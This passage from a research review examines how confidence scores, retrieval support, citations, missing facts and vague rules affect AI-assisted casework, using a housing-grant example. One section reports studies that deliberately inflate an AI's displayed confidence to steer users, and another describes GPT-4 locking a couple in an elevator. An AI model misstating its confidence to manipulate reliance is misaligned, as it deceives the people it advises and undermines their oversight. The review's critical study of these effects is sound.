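To see whether misalignment occurs in practice, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed about 15,000 judgements by 471 people in the United States on four tasks: dating paintings, identifying cities from photographs, detecting sarcasm and guessing whether a person earned more than $50,000. On average, people's confidence moved further towards "yes" the higher the AI's score was, whatever they had thought at first, which supports the assumption that people use monotone policies. The city task had only one reversal, fewer than any other task, and was the only one on which people with AI advice did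 better than the AI alone. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advise caution about this result because they had only four tasks, which also differed in other ways.

A later experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), gives stronger evidence. In it, 703 people played an online card game with an AI whose alignment the researchers could vary. People made better decisions when alignment was higher, and multicalibration increased alignment and decision quality. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) adds that alignment can make the best policy easier to learn. In data from two human-subject studies, a learner that assumed perfect alignment could lose less while learning than one that did not, even when alignment was imperfect.

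### Calibration and single answers

Most experiments on how calibration affects reliance test a simpler case, in which an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a scripted AI's answer labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles, compared with about 26% for people working alone in a pilot.

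Fregosi and colleagues found that participants' accuracy rose by 20 points on puzzles with "calibrated" confidence and by 2 points on puzzles with "miscalibrated" confidence. This may be weaker evidence for calibration than it seems, because the labels have an unusual meaning. An answer counts as calibrated if it is right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence (eight puzzles), and as miscalibrated if it is wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence (seven puzzles). The other five puzzles had medium confidence.

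A housing assistant that shows 90% confidence on ten files and is right on nine is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense. Fregosi and colleagues would call the nine right answers calibrated and the wrong one miscalibrated, so their label depends on whether each answer is correct. Someone who accepted every high-confidence answer and ignored every low-confidence one would gain on the "calibrated" puzzles and could only lose on the "miscalibrated" ones, however well calibrated the AI was in the usual sense.

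Fregosi and colleagues measure automation bias with an index that rises as people give up right answers to follow wrong advice. The index was 0.46 for miscalibrated advice and 0.14 for calibrated advice. It was also 0.46 for high-confidence advice and 0.14 for low-confidence advice, because on the puzzles where the advice was wrong, high confidence counted as miscalibrated and low confidence as calibrated.

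The experiment shows that people respond strongly to confidence labels even when the labels are barely informative. Participants were more willing to accept wrong advice when it was labeled high confidence, and they often rejected right advice labeled low confidence. They all saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the 18-point gap. The experiment can't show how much an office would gain by recalibrating its assistant, since no participant worked with an AI that was well calibrated overall.

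### Hidden and disclosed miscalibration

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the AI's overall calibration instead. Participants judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with help from an AI. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People working alone identified about 65% of the photographs correctly.

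Each of the two experiments had 126 participants, divided into three groups. Participants completed ten practice tasks, then 30 more without feedback. In one experiment, nobody told them about the AI's calibration. In the other, they read before practising that the AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and they received feedback during practice. The table shows how often participants switched to the AI's answer when it was right and when it was wrong, and how much their accuracy rose with advice.

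| AI's average confidence | Calibration disclosed | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Rise in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 17% | 30% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | 27% | 28% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 27% | 41% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 20% | 32% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | 27% | 29% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 20% | 32% | 8.0 points |

(The switching rates for right advice are low partly because they appear to include tasks on which participants already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch.)

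A gap of only ten points between confidence and accuracy removed about 40% of the benefit of advice. When participants were not told how well calibrated the AI was, the overconfident AI led them to accept more wrong answers but no more right ones, and the underconfident AI led them to accept fewer right ones. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one described its calibration correctly.

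With disclosure, about three quarters of participants recognised the miscalibration, but this did not fix their reliance. Those with the overconfident AI accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so their accuracy rose by about the same amount as without disclosure. Their trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although the predictions were exactly as accurate as before. Participants with the underconfident AI should have relied on it more after disclosure, but their trust in its predictions also fell, and their reliance hardly changed. Both groups seem to have taken a fault in the confidence score as a fault in the answers.

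The wording of the disclosure may have contributed. The disclosure illustrated overconfidence with an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. That gap is twice the real one, so someone who took the example literally would have discounted the scores too much. Ten tasks may also be too little practice. Participants in *Learning to Trust* learned to correct for a biased score over 50 trials with feedback.

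Warning the housing office's caseworkers that "the assistant tends to be overconfident" might do little good by itself. The office would do better to correct the scores, or to tell caseworkers how often recommendations with each score are right, for example that those marked 90% are right 80% of the time. Li and colleagues did not test giving people this information.

### Inflating confidence on purpose

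If people misuse calibrated scores in a predictable way, a designer could distort the scores to compensate. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on the four tasks that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez later analysed. The "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated, with an error of 0.074.

They began by recording how people responded to its advice. Participants changed their response only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would change their response and another to predict by how much. They then looked for the distortion of the AI's confidence that would make the predicted final answers most accurate. If A is the log-odds of the AI's confidence in its answer, the log-odds on display are

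α × A + β

Here α determines how quickly the displayed confidence rises with the real one, and β sets the minimum displayed confidence. With α = 1 and β = 1, an AI that is 60% confident displays 80%. The recommended answer never changes. The best distortion found had a large β, which suggests that people tend to ignore advice unless the displayed confidence is fairly high.

In new experiments with 50 people per task, participants were randomly assigned to see the original or the inflated confidence. Inflating the confidence improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks in the United States. On the two tasks tested in the United Kingdom, it raised accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities.

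In the housing example, suppose the caseworker is right 70% of the time but overrates her own judgement, so she follows the assistant only when it displays more than 80%. On files where a calibrated score would be 75%, she keeps her own answer and is right on 70%. If the screen shows 85% instead, she follows the assistant and is right on 75%, because the inflated score offsets her bias. However, a colleague who is right on 80% of these files and has no such bias would also follow the assistant, and their accuracy would fall by five percentage points.

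Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that an overconfident AI helped people less than a calibrated one. The results may differ because of how much better each AI was than the people it advised. Li and colleagues' AI was right on 70% of photographs and people on 65%, so there was little under-reliance to correct. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments, the AI was right on 90% of paintings and people alone on 64%. In their simulations, the benefit of inflating the AI's confidence also grew with its accuracy, from 0.7 points at 75% to 3.1 points at 85%. Inflating confidence seems to help when people rely too little on a much better adviser, and to do harm otherwise.

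Fregosi and colleagues object that inflated confidence could strengthen automation bias when the stakes are high and users can't tell that it is inflated. Their data show that people accept wrong advice more readily when it looks confident, but this supports the objection only indirectly because of how they define calibration. Li and colleagues worry that a supplier able to adjust confidence to improve decisions could also manipulate it to serve its own interests. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and write that it is not currently suitable for practical use.

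Inflating the scores may also stop helping in practice. Participants received no feedback on individual questions, so they couldn't discover the inflation. A caseworker who saw results could learn to discount the scores, which would cancel the benefit. If she later found out that the distortion was deliberate, she might stop trusting the assistant's answers too, as people did after disclosure in Li and colleagues' experiment. People could also have done better without inflated scores. On paintings, those who saw the uninflated advice were right about 76% of the time, but would have been right 90% of the time if they had always followed it.

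### Operators' confidence in themselves

To apply the rule for when to follow the assistant, the caseworker also has to know her own accuracy, and working with an AI can distort her sense of it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, and rated their confidence in each of their own answers. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80%, so it was close to calibrated.

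Participants' confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's, rising for some who had been less sure than the AI and falling for some who had been more sure. The shift weakened but persisted when they went back to working alone. Their accuracy without the AI's help was about 64% and did not change significantly between stages. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so any further move towards its confidence made them more overconfident.

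Immediate feedback reduced the drift, and participants who received it showed no significant shift once the AI was gone. The cause is somewhat uncertain, because everyone worked with the same AI and no comparison group answered all 120 questions alone. Practice could also have changed people's confidence.

Li and Steyvers's formula gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost when an operator overestimates herself. If the operator who is right 70% of the time believes she is right 80% of the time, she will keep her own answer too often. With the AI that is 70% accurate and discriminates well, their joint accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, because few of the AI's scores lie near her threshold. With the AI that is 75% accurate and discriminates poorly, it falls by about 2 points, which makes her slightly less accurate than if she had ignored the scores and always followed the AI.

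Drift would also make human-aligned scores harder to maintain. A multicalibrated score depends on what the caseworker's "medium" and "high" confidence meant when the office collected its data. If months of working with the assistant lead her to rate many cases "high" that she would once have rated "medium," the office will have to recalibrate the scores with recent files.

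## Retrieval support and whether the sources justify the answer

Two recommendations can both score 80% and still differ in how well their sources support them. One may rest on a rule that settles the case, the other on a leaflet that only mentions the subject. Retrieval support is whether the sources a system found justify its answer. (Missing case facts and unclear rules can also make advice weak, but these are separate problems.)

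### How a system finds its sources

The housing assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, so its language model answers from documents as well as from what it learned in training. The process has four steps:

1. Developers split the rules, leaflets and guidance into short passages and store them in an index.
2. When a question arrives, the system scores each passage by its similarity to the question.
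3. The system copies the highest-scoring passages into the model's prompt.
4. The model writes an answer from them, often with citations.

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) scored passages in a common way, with half of each score coming from keyword matches and half from comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The model received the five highest-scoring passages. This kind of score measures how well a passage fits the topic, so a misleading passage can rank as high as a truthful one.

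A passage is similar to a question if it has much the same words or meaning, and relevant if it bears on the answer. It is sufficient if it contains enough for a definite answer, and true if its content is correct. Suppose the question is whether a lodger with no lease is eligible for a grant when her host has asked her to leave. The system might find these four passages:

| Passage | Similar | Relevant | Sufficient | True |
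|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A host must give a lodger reasonable notice to leave." | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "Lodgers who meet the conditions in section 4 can receive up to $800." (The limit is now $2,000.) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Only applicants with a written lease are eligible." (The city has repealed this rule.) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "A lodger is eligible, with or without a lease, if her host has asked her to leave." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

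The passage about the $800 limit is similar and relevant, but out of date, and it doesn't settle the question without section 4. The repealed rule is more dangerous because it gives a clear but wrong answer.

### Sufficient context

When a RAG system gives a wrong answer, either the passages lacked the information or the model misused it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates these cases by having a language model read the question and the passages. The model labels the passages sufficient if they support a definite, plausible answer, and insufficient if the information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, a passage that says only "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. The passage becomes sufficient if it also mentions that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

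The labelling model doesn't need the correct answer, so a system can use it on live questions. For the same reason, the label doesn't show whether the passages are true, and the repealed lease rule counts as sufficient.

To test the method, people labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and contexts by hand. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, agreed with them on 93% of the pairs. Searching the passages for the correct answer gave the right label for 81%, but this search requires knowing the answer in advance.

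Joren and colleagues then tested several models from 2024 on three sets of questions. When the context was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Retrieval also made them abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop was desirable, because the passages often contained the answer, but some of the new answers were wrong.

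A system that refused to answer whenever its context was insufficient would also lose many right answers. The leading models were right on 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. They had sometimes learned the answer in training, guessed correctly between two options, or filled a gap in the passages. Such an answer might help the caseworker, but she could not verify it from the sources on her screen.

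Joren and colleagues therefore combined the label with the model's stated or estimated confidence in a logistic regression:

log-odds that the answer is wrong = a + b × confidence + c × s

Here s is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 otherwise. The method fits a, b and c to answers that someone has already checked. The system withholds an answer when the predicted risk of error is too high.

The label can help even when the confidence score is calibrated. Suppose the housing assistant displays 80% confidence on each of 100 recommendations, and 80 of them are right. Sixty have sufficient sources and are right 90% of the time, while the other 40 have insufficient sources and are right 65% of the time. A caseworker who follows every recommendation gets 80 files right. If the caseworker's own judgment is right 75% of the time in both groups, following only the 60 well-supported recommendations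 and deciding the other 40 files alone would get 84 right.

In Joren and colleagues' tests, adding the label raised accuracy on the questions the models answered by 2 to 10 percentage points in the better cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5 points on one set of questions when it answered about 70% of them. But for one smaller model that got 18% of a difficult set right, the fitted value of c was 0, so the label did not change its confidence.

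### Supported, refuted and insufficient

A sufficient context does not mean that the assistant used it correctly. If the passages include the current rule on lodgers and the assistant still recommends refusal, the context is sufficient but contradicts the recommendation. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, therefore judge the passages against a particular answer, with three labels:

- Supported means that the passages establish the answer's central factual content.
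- Refuted means that they contradict at least one of its central claims.
- Insufficient covers everything else, including a missing step in the reasoning or a conflict that the passages don't resolve.

Their system answers only when the label is "supported". It abstains when the label is "refuted" or "insufficient", but a caseworker would treat these two labels differently. "Refuted" suggests that the recommendation is wrong, while "insufficient" suggests that she should look for another source.

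Qiu and colleagues argue that sufficiency is a property of the whole set of passages. One rule might offer grants to people who lose their homes through no fault of their own, and another might classify a lodger whose host asks her to leave as not at fault. Both rules are needed to justify giving the lodger a grant, but a system that relies on the single most supportive passage could approve it after finding only the first. Averaging across passages can hide a contradiction. If one passage has a 0.95 probability of refuting the recommendation and four unrelated ones have 0.02 each, the average is only about 0.21.

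SURE-RAG first estimates the probabilities that each passage supports, refutes or has no bearing on the answer. It then looks at the whole set, including the strongest support, the strongest contradiction and how much the passages disagree, to choose a label. The score that determines whether it answers is

score = P(supported) − β × u

where u measures the uncertainty in the evidence and β is the weight the developers give it.

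Qiu and colleagues tested SURE-RAG on 4,026 examples built from multi-step questions, some with a necessary fact removed or the answer altered. When each method answered only the 30% of questions it scored highest, 16% of SURE-RAG's answers lacked support, compared with 26% for averaging and 32% for using the strongest passage. When each method answered 50% of questions, SURE-RAG's rate was 36%, only slightly lower than the 38% for averaging.

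These results may not carry over to an office. Some of SURE-RAG's accuracy came from retrieval scores that reflected how the researchers had built the examples. It beat GPT-4o on those examples but was much worse than GPT-4o at spotting unsafe answers in a separate collection of naturally occurring errors.

### Sources that cover part of the question

Many questions to a caseworker have several parts, and the sources may answer only some of them. Mohammadi (2026) tested this in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* with 30 cases about UK immigration, international education and software. In one, a visa applicant asks whether he must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether his family is covered. The supplied material might answer the first and third parts but not the second.

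Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts its material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. When Mohammadi added a sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and point out any gaps, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. Much of this problem is therefore easy to fix, at least when the gap is clear.

The remaining errors mostly overstated the source. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". In the housing office, a rule that lodgers "may" qualify could become a statement that they do. The caseworker would find that the citation led to a real source, and might not notice the difference.

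It is unclear how common these overstatements are, because estimates vary with the judging model. With the added instruction, one model found unsupported additions in 2% of Claude's answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's, while a stronger one found them in 17% and 19%. Mohammadi's own labels agreed with the stronger model on only 22 of 30 parts, so people may also find it hard to decide when a paraphrase adds to its source.

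Developers can also train a model to answer only when it has enough evidence. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, gave a small model each question with four levels of evidence: unrelated, partial, just sufficient, and sufficient with extra material. For 81% of questions, the trained model first favoured answering at the just-sufficient level, compared with 78% for the best alternative method. A model trained only on sufficient evidence answered at every level. Extra material sometimes made the model trained with the new method less likely to give an answer it had already found.

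### A convincing passage with the wrong answer

Setiawan's experiment tested missing evidence and misleading evidence separately. It used three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, and GRAB-RAG, a benchmark that pairs the same questions with different passages. In the missing condition, none of the five passages contained the answer. In the misleading condition, Setiawan replaced the right answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one, and the other four passages did not contain the answer. For example, Setiawan changed the name of a song's singer from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer.

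Models told to abstain if the context was insufficient answered at most 3% of the time when the context lacked the answer. When given a misleading passage, they answered between 13.6% and 74.3% of the time, depending on the model and question set. Of those answers, 63% repeated the error planted in the passage and 3% were correct.

The table shows averages for five methods. A good method has a low figure in the middle column and a high figure in the right column.

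| Method | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with correct passages |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about abstaining | 58% | 92% |
| Told to abstain if the context is insufficient | 42% | 79% |
| Told to reason about sufficiency first | 38% | 79% |
| Abstains if the answer conflicts with one the model gives from memory | 13% | 33% |
| Abstains if a passage contradicts the answer from memory | 14% | 55% |

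Reasoning about whether a passage contains enough information to answer the question helped little, because misleading passages do. Comparing the answer with the model's memory caught more errors but also blocked many answers based on correct passages. This would be a particular problem for housing rules. If the model learned the old rule in training, the check would reject the new one. If the index also contains the old rule, the passage would match the model's memory, and the check would accept the outdated answer.

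Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading passage as a failure, which is strict. Without any passages, the models answered only 12% of these questions correctly, so in most cases they had little basis for noticing the swap, and answering from a clear and relevant source could be reasonable. The experiment is better evidence that an instruction to abstain can't replace checking the sources. The housing office would probably gain more by removing repealed rules from the index than by adding another warning to the prompt.

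Larger models might do better, but Setiawan did not test them. Earlier research that Setiawan cites found that leading models also tend to accept coherent passages that contradict what they learned in training.

### Do citations raise trust?

Retrieval can be useful even when it doesn't improve the answers. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Adding passages from guidelines slightly lowered the scores of its answers, and the scores fell more for larger models than for smaller ones. The developers kept retrieval partly because it links each claim to a passage that a clinician can check.

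That benefit depends on people checking the sources, because citations alone are a poor guide to an answer's quality. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that chatbots' citation rates did not track their accuracy. If citations raise trust regardless of accuracy, they could lead people to rely more on weak advice.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect trust with 303 people, who each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. Each group saw answers with zero, one or five citations. The citations were either search results for the answer or random links from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

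Ding and colleagues found that citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Average ratings were 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was not significant. Ratings were 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones, but still about 0.13 points higher than with none. They conclude that even random citations raise trust, but they did not test the 0.13-point difference directly.

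The gap between random and valid citations is also hard to explain. Citations appeared as numbers such as [1], and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over one. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). In the rest, random and valid citations looked the same, so the content of the links could not have directly affected trust. Chance differences between the groups may account for much of the gap. The analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

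*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 4,927 people in the United States rated answers from Google's AI search on subjects such as vaccines and inflation. References raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, a small but statistically clear effect. Replacing one reference with a broken or irrelevant link changed trust by −0.02 points, which was not significant. This shows that people rarely react to one bad reference among several, but not how they would react if every reference were bad.

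### How often people check

Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment who checked citations tended to trust the answers less. Each extra point of trust went with about 0.06 fewer checks per answer. Ding and colleagues interpret checking as a sign of doubt, which is plausible, but an odd web address may also create doubt, or a difficult question may cause both doubt and checking. The data can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers randomly assigned citations but let participants choose whether to check them. Participants checked a citation by moving the mouse over its number, which revealed only a web address, so the result doesn't show what happens when people read a source.

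Li and Aral, by contrast, found that people who trusted an answer more clicked slightly more on its page. Their count included clicks on the rating questions, so it is a poor measure of checking. Still, the finding is another reason to doubt that checking reliably indicates distrust.

In other studies, people also seldom opened the sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even when judging accuracy, students hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction with the answers was mostly above 4 out of 5.

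Checking appears to be rarer in ordinary use. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults throughout March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, Google's summary above the search results. The count included at most three sources per summary, and many searches matter too little to justify a check.

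A caseworker is responsible for her decisions, so she may check citations more often than someone searching at home. But if each of her forty files has five citations, spending one minute on each citation would take more than three hours. She would have to choose which to open, and citations that all look alike don't help her choose.

A visible label might affect trust more than a reference does. In one part of Li and Aral's experiment, green highlighting marked statements for which Google had found similar content, and orange marked those for which it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. When the researchers removed the green marks and left the orange ones, trust fell by 0.34 points, about 16 times the change from a bad reference. People evidently notice signs of support that they can see without clicking. However, participants rated each answer as a whole, so we can't tell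 whether they became more doubtful of the statements marked in orange or of the entire answer.

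## Data completeness, policy certainty and how the signals combine

Even if the assistant finds the right rule, its advice may be weakly supported. The file may lack a fact the rule depends on, or the rule may not determine the answer even when the caseworker has every fact.

### Missing facts that could change the decision

Data completeness means that the facts a decision needs are present, current and consistent. The rule determines which facts those are. Suppose the city gives emergency grants to people who are about to lose their home and have a monthly income below $2,500. A file with a notice to leave and last month's pay slip may be complete, but a file with forty documents is incomplete if none of them proves income.

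Even when a document is in the file, the fact it is meant to establish can remain uncertain. A pay slip from last spring may be out of date, and a pay slip for $1,900 contradicts a bank statement showing wages of $2,600 for the same month. In either case, the caseworker can treat income as having several possible values.

Some missing facts don't affect the decision. The caseworker can check by entering each plausible value for the missing fact, leaving the rest of the file unchanged, and seeing whether the recommendation changes. If the applicant earns $1,900 and a missing benefit letter could add at most $300, her income stays below the limit and the office doesn't need to wait for the letter. If the letter could add $900, the office needs it because that amount could put her over the limit.

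The same-decision probability puts a number on this test. It is the probability that the decision would stay the same if the decision-maker learned all the missing facts:

same-decision probability = Σ P(h given e) × s(h)

Here e stands for the known facts and h for one possible set of values for the missing ones. The term s(h) is 1 if knowing h would leave the decision unchanged and 0 otherwise. Chen, Choi and Darwiche show in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability* that this probability can help people decide when to stop gathering information and what to look for next.

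The same-decision probability, which is the chance that missing documents would leave the recommendation unchanged, differs from confidence. Suppose the assistant is 60% confident that each of two applicants is eligible. For the first, the doubt comes from a vague rule and no missing document would change the recommendation, so the same-decision probability is 1. For the second, a missing letter will settle the question and has a 60% chance of confirming eligibility, so the same-decision probability is 0.6. Waiting for more documents could therefore improve only the second recommendation.

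Testing missing facts one at a time can overlook a problem. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) gives a numerical example in which neither of two unknown facts changes the most probable answer alone, but the two together do. In the housing office, an applicant with $1,900 in wages might also earn $400 a month from a second job, and she might receive $350 in child support. Either amount alone would leave her under the $2,500 limit, but both would bring her income to $2,650. If each fact independently has a 20% chance of being true, the same-decision probability is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96.

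Three missing yes-or-no facts have eight combinations, which the office can easily try. Twenty have over a million, and Chen and colleagues describe the exact calculation as highly intractable in general. A language model may also change its answer between runs on the same input, so the office would need to run each version several times to tell whether a missing fact changes the advice. More seriously, the test assumes that the assistant uses the fact correctly. If the assistant ignores income altogether, changing the income will never change its advice, and a file with no proof of income will appear complete.

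### Missing, outdated, conflicting and vague rules

Policy certainty is whether the rule that turns the facts into a decision is clear, in force and covers the case. It can be low for several reasons:

| Problem | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | No rule covers people who live on boats | A decision by someone with authority to fill the gap |
| Outdated rule | The rule limits grants to a rent index that the city no longer publishes | Confirmation of which limit now applies |
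| Conflicting rules | One rule bars anyone who had a grant last year, and another guarantees help to families with children | A decision on which rule takes precedence |
| Vague term | Applicants must have "no suitable alternative accommodation", and this one can sleep on her sister's sofa | An authoritative interpretation of "suitable" |

A missing rule can look like a failed search, since the assistant finds nothing in either case. An outdated rule is a retrieval problem if the assistant missed a newer one, but if the city never replaced it, another search will not help. Someone who knows the rulebook may have to determine which problem it is.

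*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how legal systems handle vague or conflicting rules. Agencies issue guidance on vague statutes, courts follow earlier rulings, and a hierarchy of laws settles some conflicts, as when US federal law overrides state law. The paper argues that the methods for training AI systems on written principles lack comparable safeguards.

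To illustrate the problem, they put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary elevator under Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. After it was told about a deadly epidemic and a lockdown order, the model locked a couple in the elevator to protect them. When it was later told that some time had passed, it let them out because continued confinement might do more harm than good. The First Law allows either decision, depending on what counts as harm.

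More data about an applicant cannot settle what a vague rule means. The caseworker can find out how long the sofa is, whether the sister agrees and how many people live in the flat. These facts may show that the case is easy, for example because the sister refuses. But if two experienced supervisors agree on the facts and disagree about whether "suitable" accommodation must include a bed, they can't find out who is right by learning more about the flat.

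Research on how people interpret text provides some evidence for this. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which people judged whether one statement followed from another. On many examples, people still disagreed after the researchers collected more judgements and provided more context.

### Measuring disagreement about a rule

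If qualified people disagree about how a rule applies to the same facts, the office can use the amount of disagreement as a measure of vagueness. Dong and colleagues ask each rater whether a rule permits a given case and whether it prohibits it. A rater who says that it permits the case and doesn't prohibit it scores 1, one who says the opposite scores 0, and one who gives the same answer to both questions scores 0.5. If x is the average score, then

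disagreement = 4 × x × (1 − x)

This is 0 if all the raters give the same clear answer and 1 if the average is 0.5. It divides exactly into two parts:

disagreement = 4 × mean of x(k) × (1 − x(k)) + 4 × variance of x(k)

Here x(k) is the score of rater k. The first part measures individual raters' doubt, and the second measures how much their scores differ.

Suppose ten supervisors consider the applicant on her sister's sofa. Six would grant, two would refuse and two can't tell. The average is 0.7 and the disagreement is 0.84, of which 0.20 comes from the two who can't tell and 0.64 from differences between supervisors. The disagreement would be 1 if five were sure she qualified and five were sure she didn't, or if none of the ten could tell.

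Those two results may call for different responses. According to Dong and colleagues, Chen and Zhang (2023) found that adding context reduced individual uncertainty, while discussion reduced disagreement between people. Ten supervisors who are all unsure might need more information about the case, whereas ten who are split evenly need to discuss the rule or ask someone to settle it.

Dong and colleagues average the score over many cases to compare rules. The average depends on which cases and raters they choose, so it isn't an absolute measure. They wanted a wide range of stakeholders as raters and often used language models to simulate them. In a test with university speech rules, the simulated scores correlated substantially with those from human raters. A housing office should use qualified officials as raters, because a landlord and a tenants' campaigner may disagree about what outcome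 they want as well as what the rule means.

Agreement among supervisors doesn't prove that their interpretation is correct. If eight of ten favour a grant, the chance that an appeal panel would agree might be more or less than 80%, and the office would have to check past rulings to find out. Measures of clarity can still predict disputes. According to Dong and colleagues, Hall and Paschal (2026) had a language model score the clarity of prediction-market contracts, which pay out depending on future events. The scores predicted which contracts people later disputed, with an AUROC of about 0.75.

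He and colleagues measure ambiguity in a similar way, using the entropy of judgements from a panel of language models, which is also lowest when all the models agree. They tested whether rewriting the rule or instructing the models how to interpret it would reduce ambiguity, using 5,000 scenarios from real conversations with chatbots. Each method made the models significantly more consistent without adding facts about the scenarios. But consistent models can all be wrong, so the office would still need someone with authority to approve the new wording.

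### Three files with the same score

Retrieval support, data completeness and policy certainty can each be expressed as a probability. Retrieval support is the chance that the assistant found the rules that govern the case. Data completeness is the chance that, if it did, the file contains the facts needed to apply those rules. Policy certainty is the chance that, if both of those conditions hold, an official with authority to interpret the rules would read them as the assistant did.

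The three files below have the same probabilities in a different order:

| File | Retrieval | Data | Policy | Product | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lodger without a lease | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.684 | Search again |
| Tenant who has changed jobs | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.684 | Ask for a new pay slip |
| Woman on her sister's sofa | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.684 | Ask for a ruling |

In the lodger's case, the assistant found a passage offering grants to lodgers "who meet the conditions in section 4", but not section 4 itself. The tenant's pay slip is from her previous job, and her new wages could plausibly put her over the income limit. The third applicant's file is nearly complete, but supervisors disagree about whether a sofa is suitable accommodation.

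A screen that showed only "68%" would give the caseworker no reason to treat these files differently. Completely resolving the weakest component raises the product from 0.684 to 0.855, while resolving the strongest raises it to only 0.72. Asking the lodger for another document would therefore delay the application for little benefit.

It can make sense to check a stronger component before the weakest one if the check is much quicker. A new search takes a minute, while a ruling may take weeks, so the caseworker might sensibly search once more before asking for a ruling on the sofa, even though retrieval is already at 0.95.

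### When multiplying is valid

Multiplying the three figures gives the probability that all three components are sound, provided that each figure assumes the earlier components are sound. This is the chain rule of probability:

P(R, D and P) = P(R) × P(D given R) × P(P given R and D)

In the formula, R, D and P in brackets mean that retrieval, data and policy are sound. Suppose the office audits 1,000 files like that of the woman on her sister's sofa. The assistant found the right rules for 950 (95%). Of those, 855 (90%) also had complete data, and officials agreed with the assistant's reading in 684 of the 855 (80%). The product of the three rates is 68.4%, or 684 of the 1,000 files.

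The calculation works even if the components aren't independent, as long as each rate uses the right denominator. If 95%, 90% and 80% were separate success rates across all 1,000 files, the share with no problem could be anywhere from 65% to 80%. It would be 65% if no file had more than one problem, since 35% of files (5% + 10% + 20%) would then have one. It would be 80% if every file with a retrieval or data problem also had a policy problem. Multiplying the separate rates gives 68.4%, which assumes the problems are independent. Unusual claims probably have more problems of every kind, so the true figure would probably be higher.

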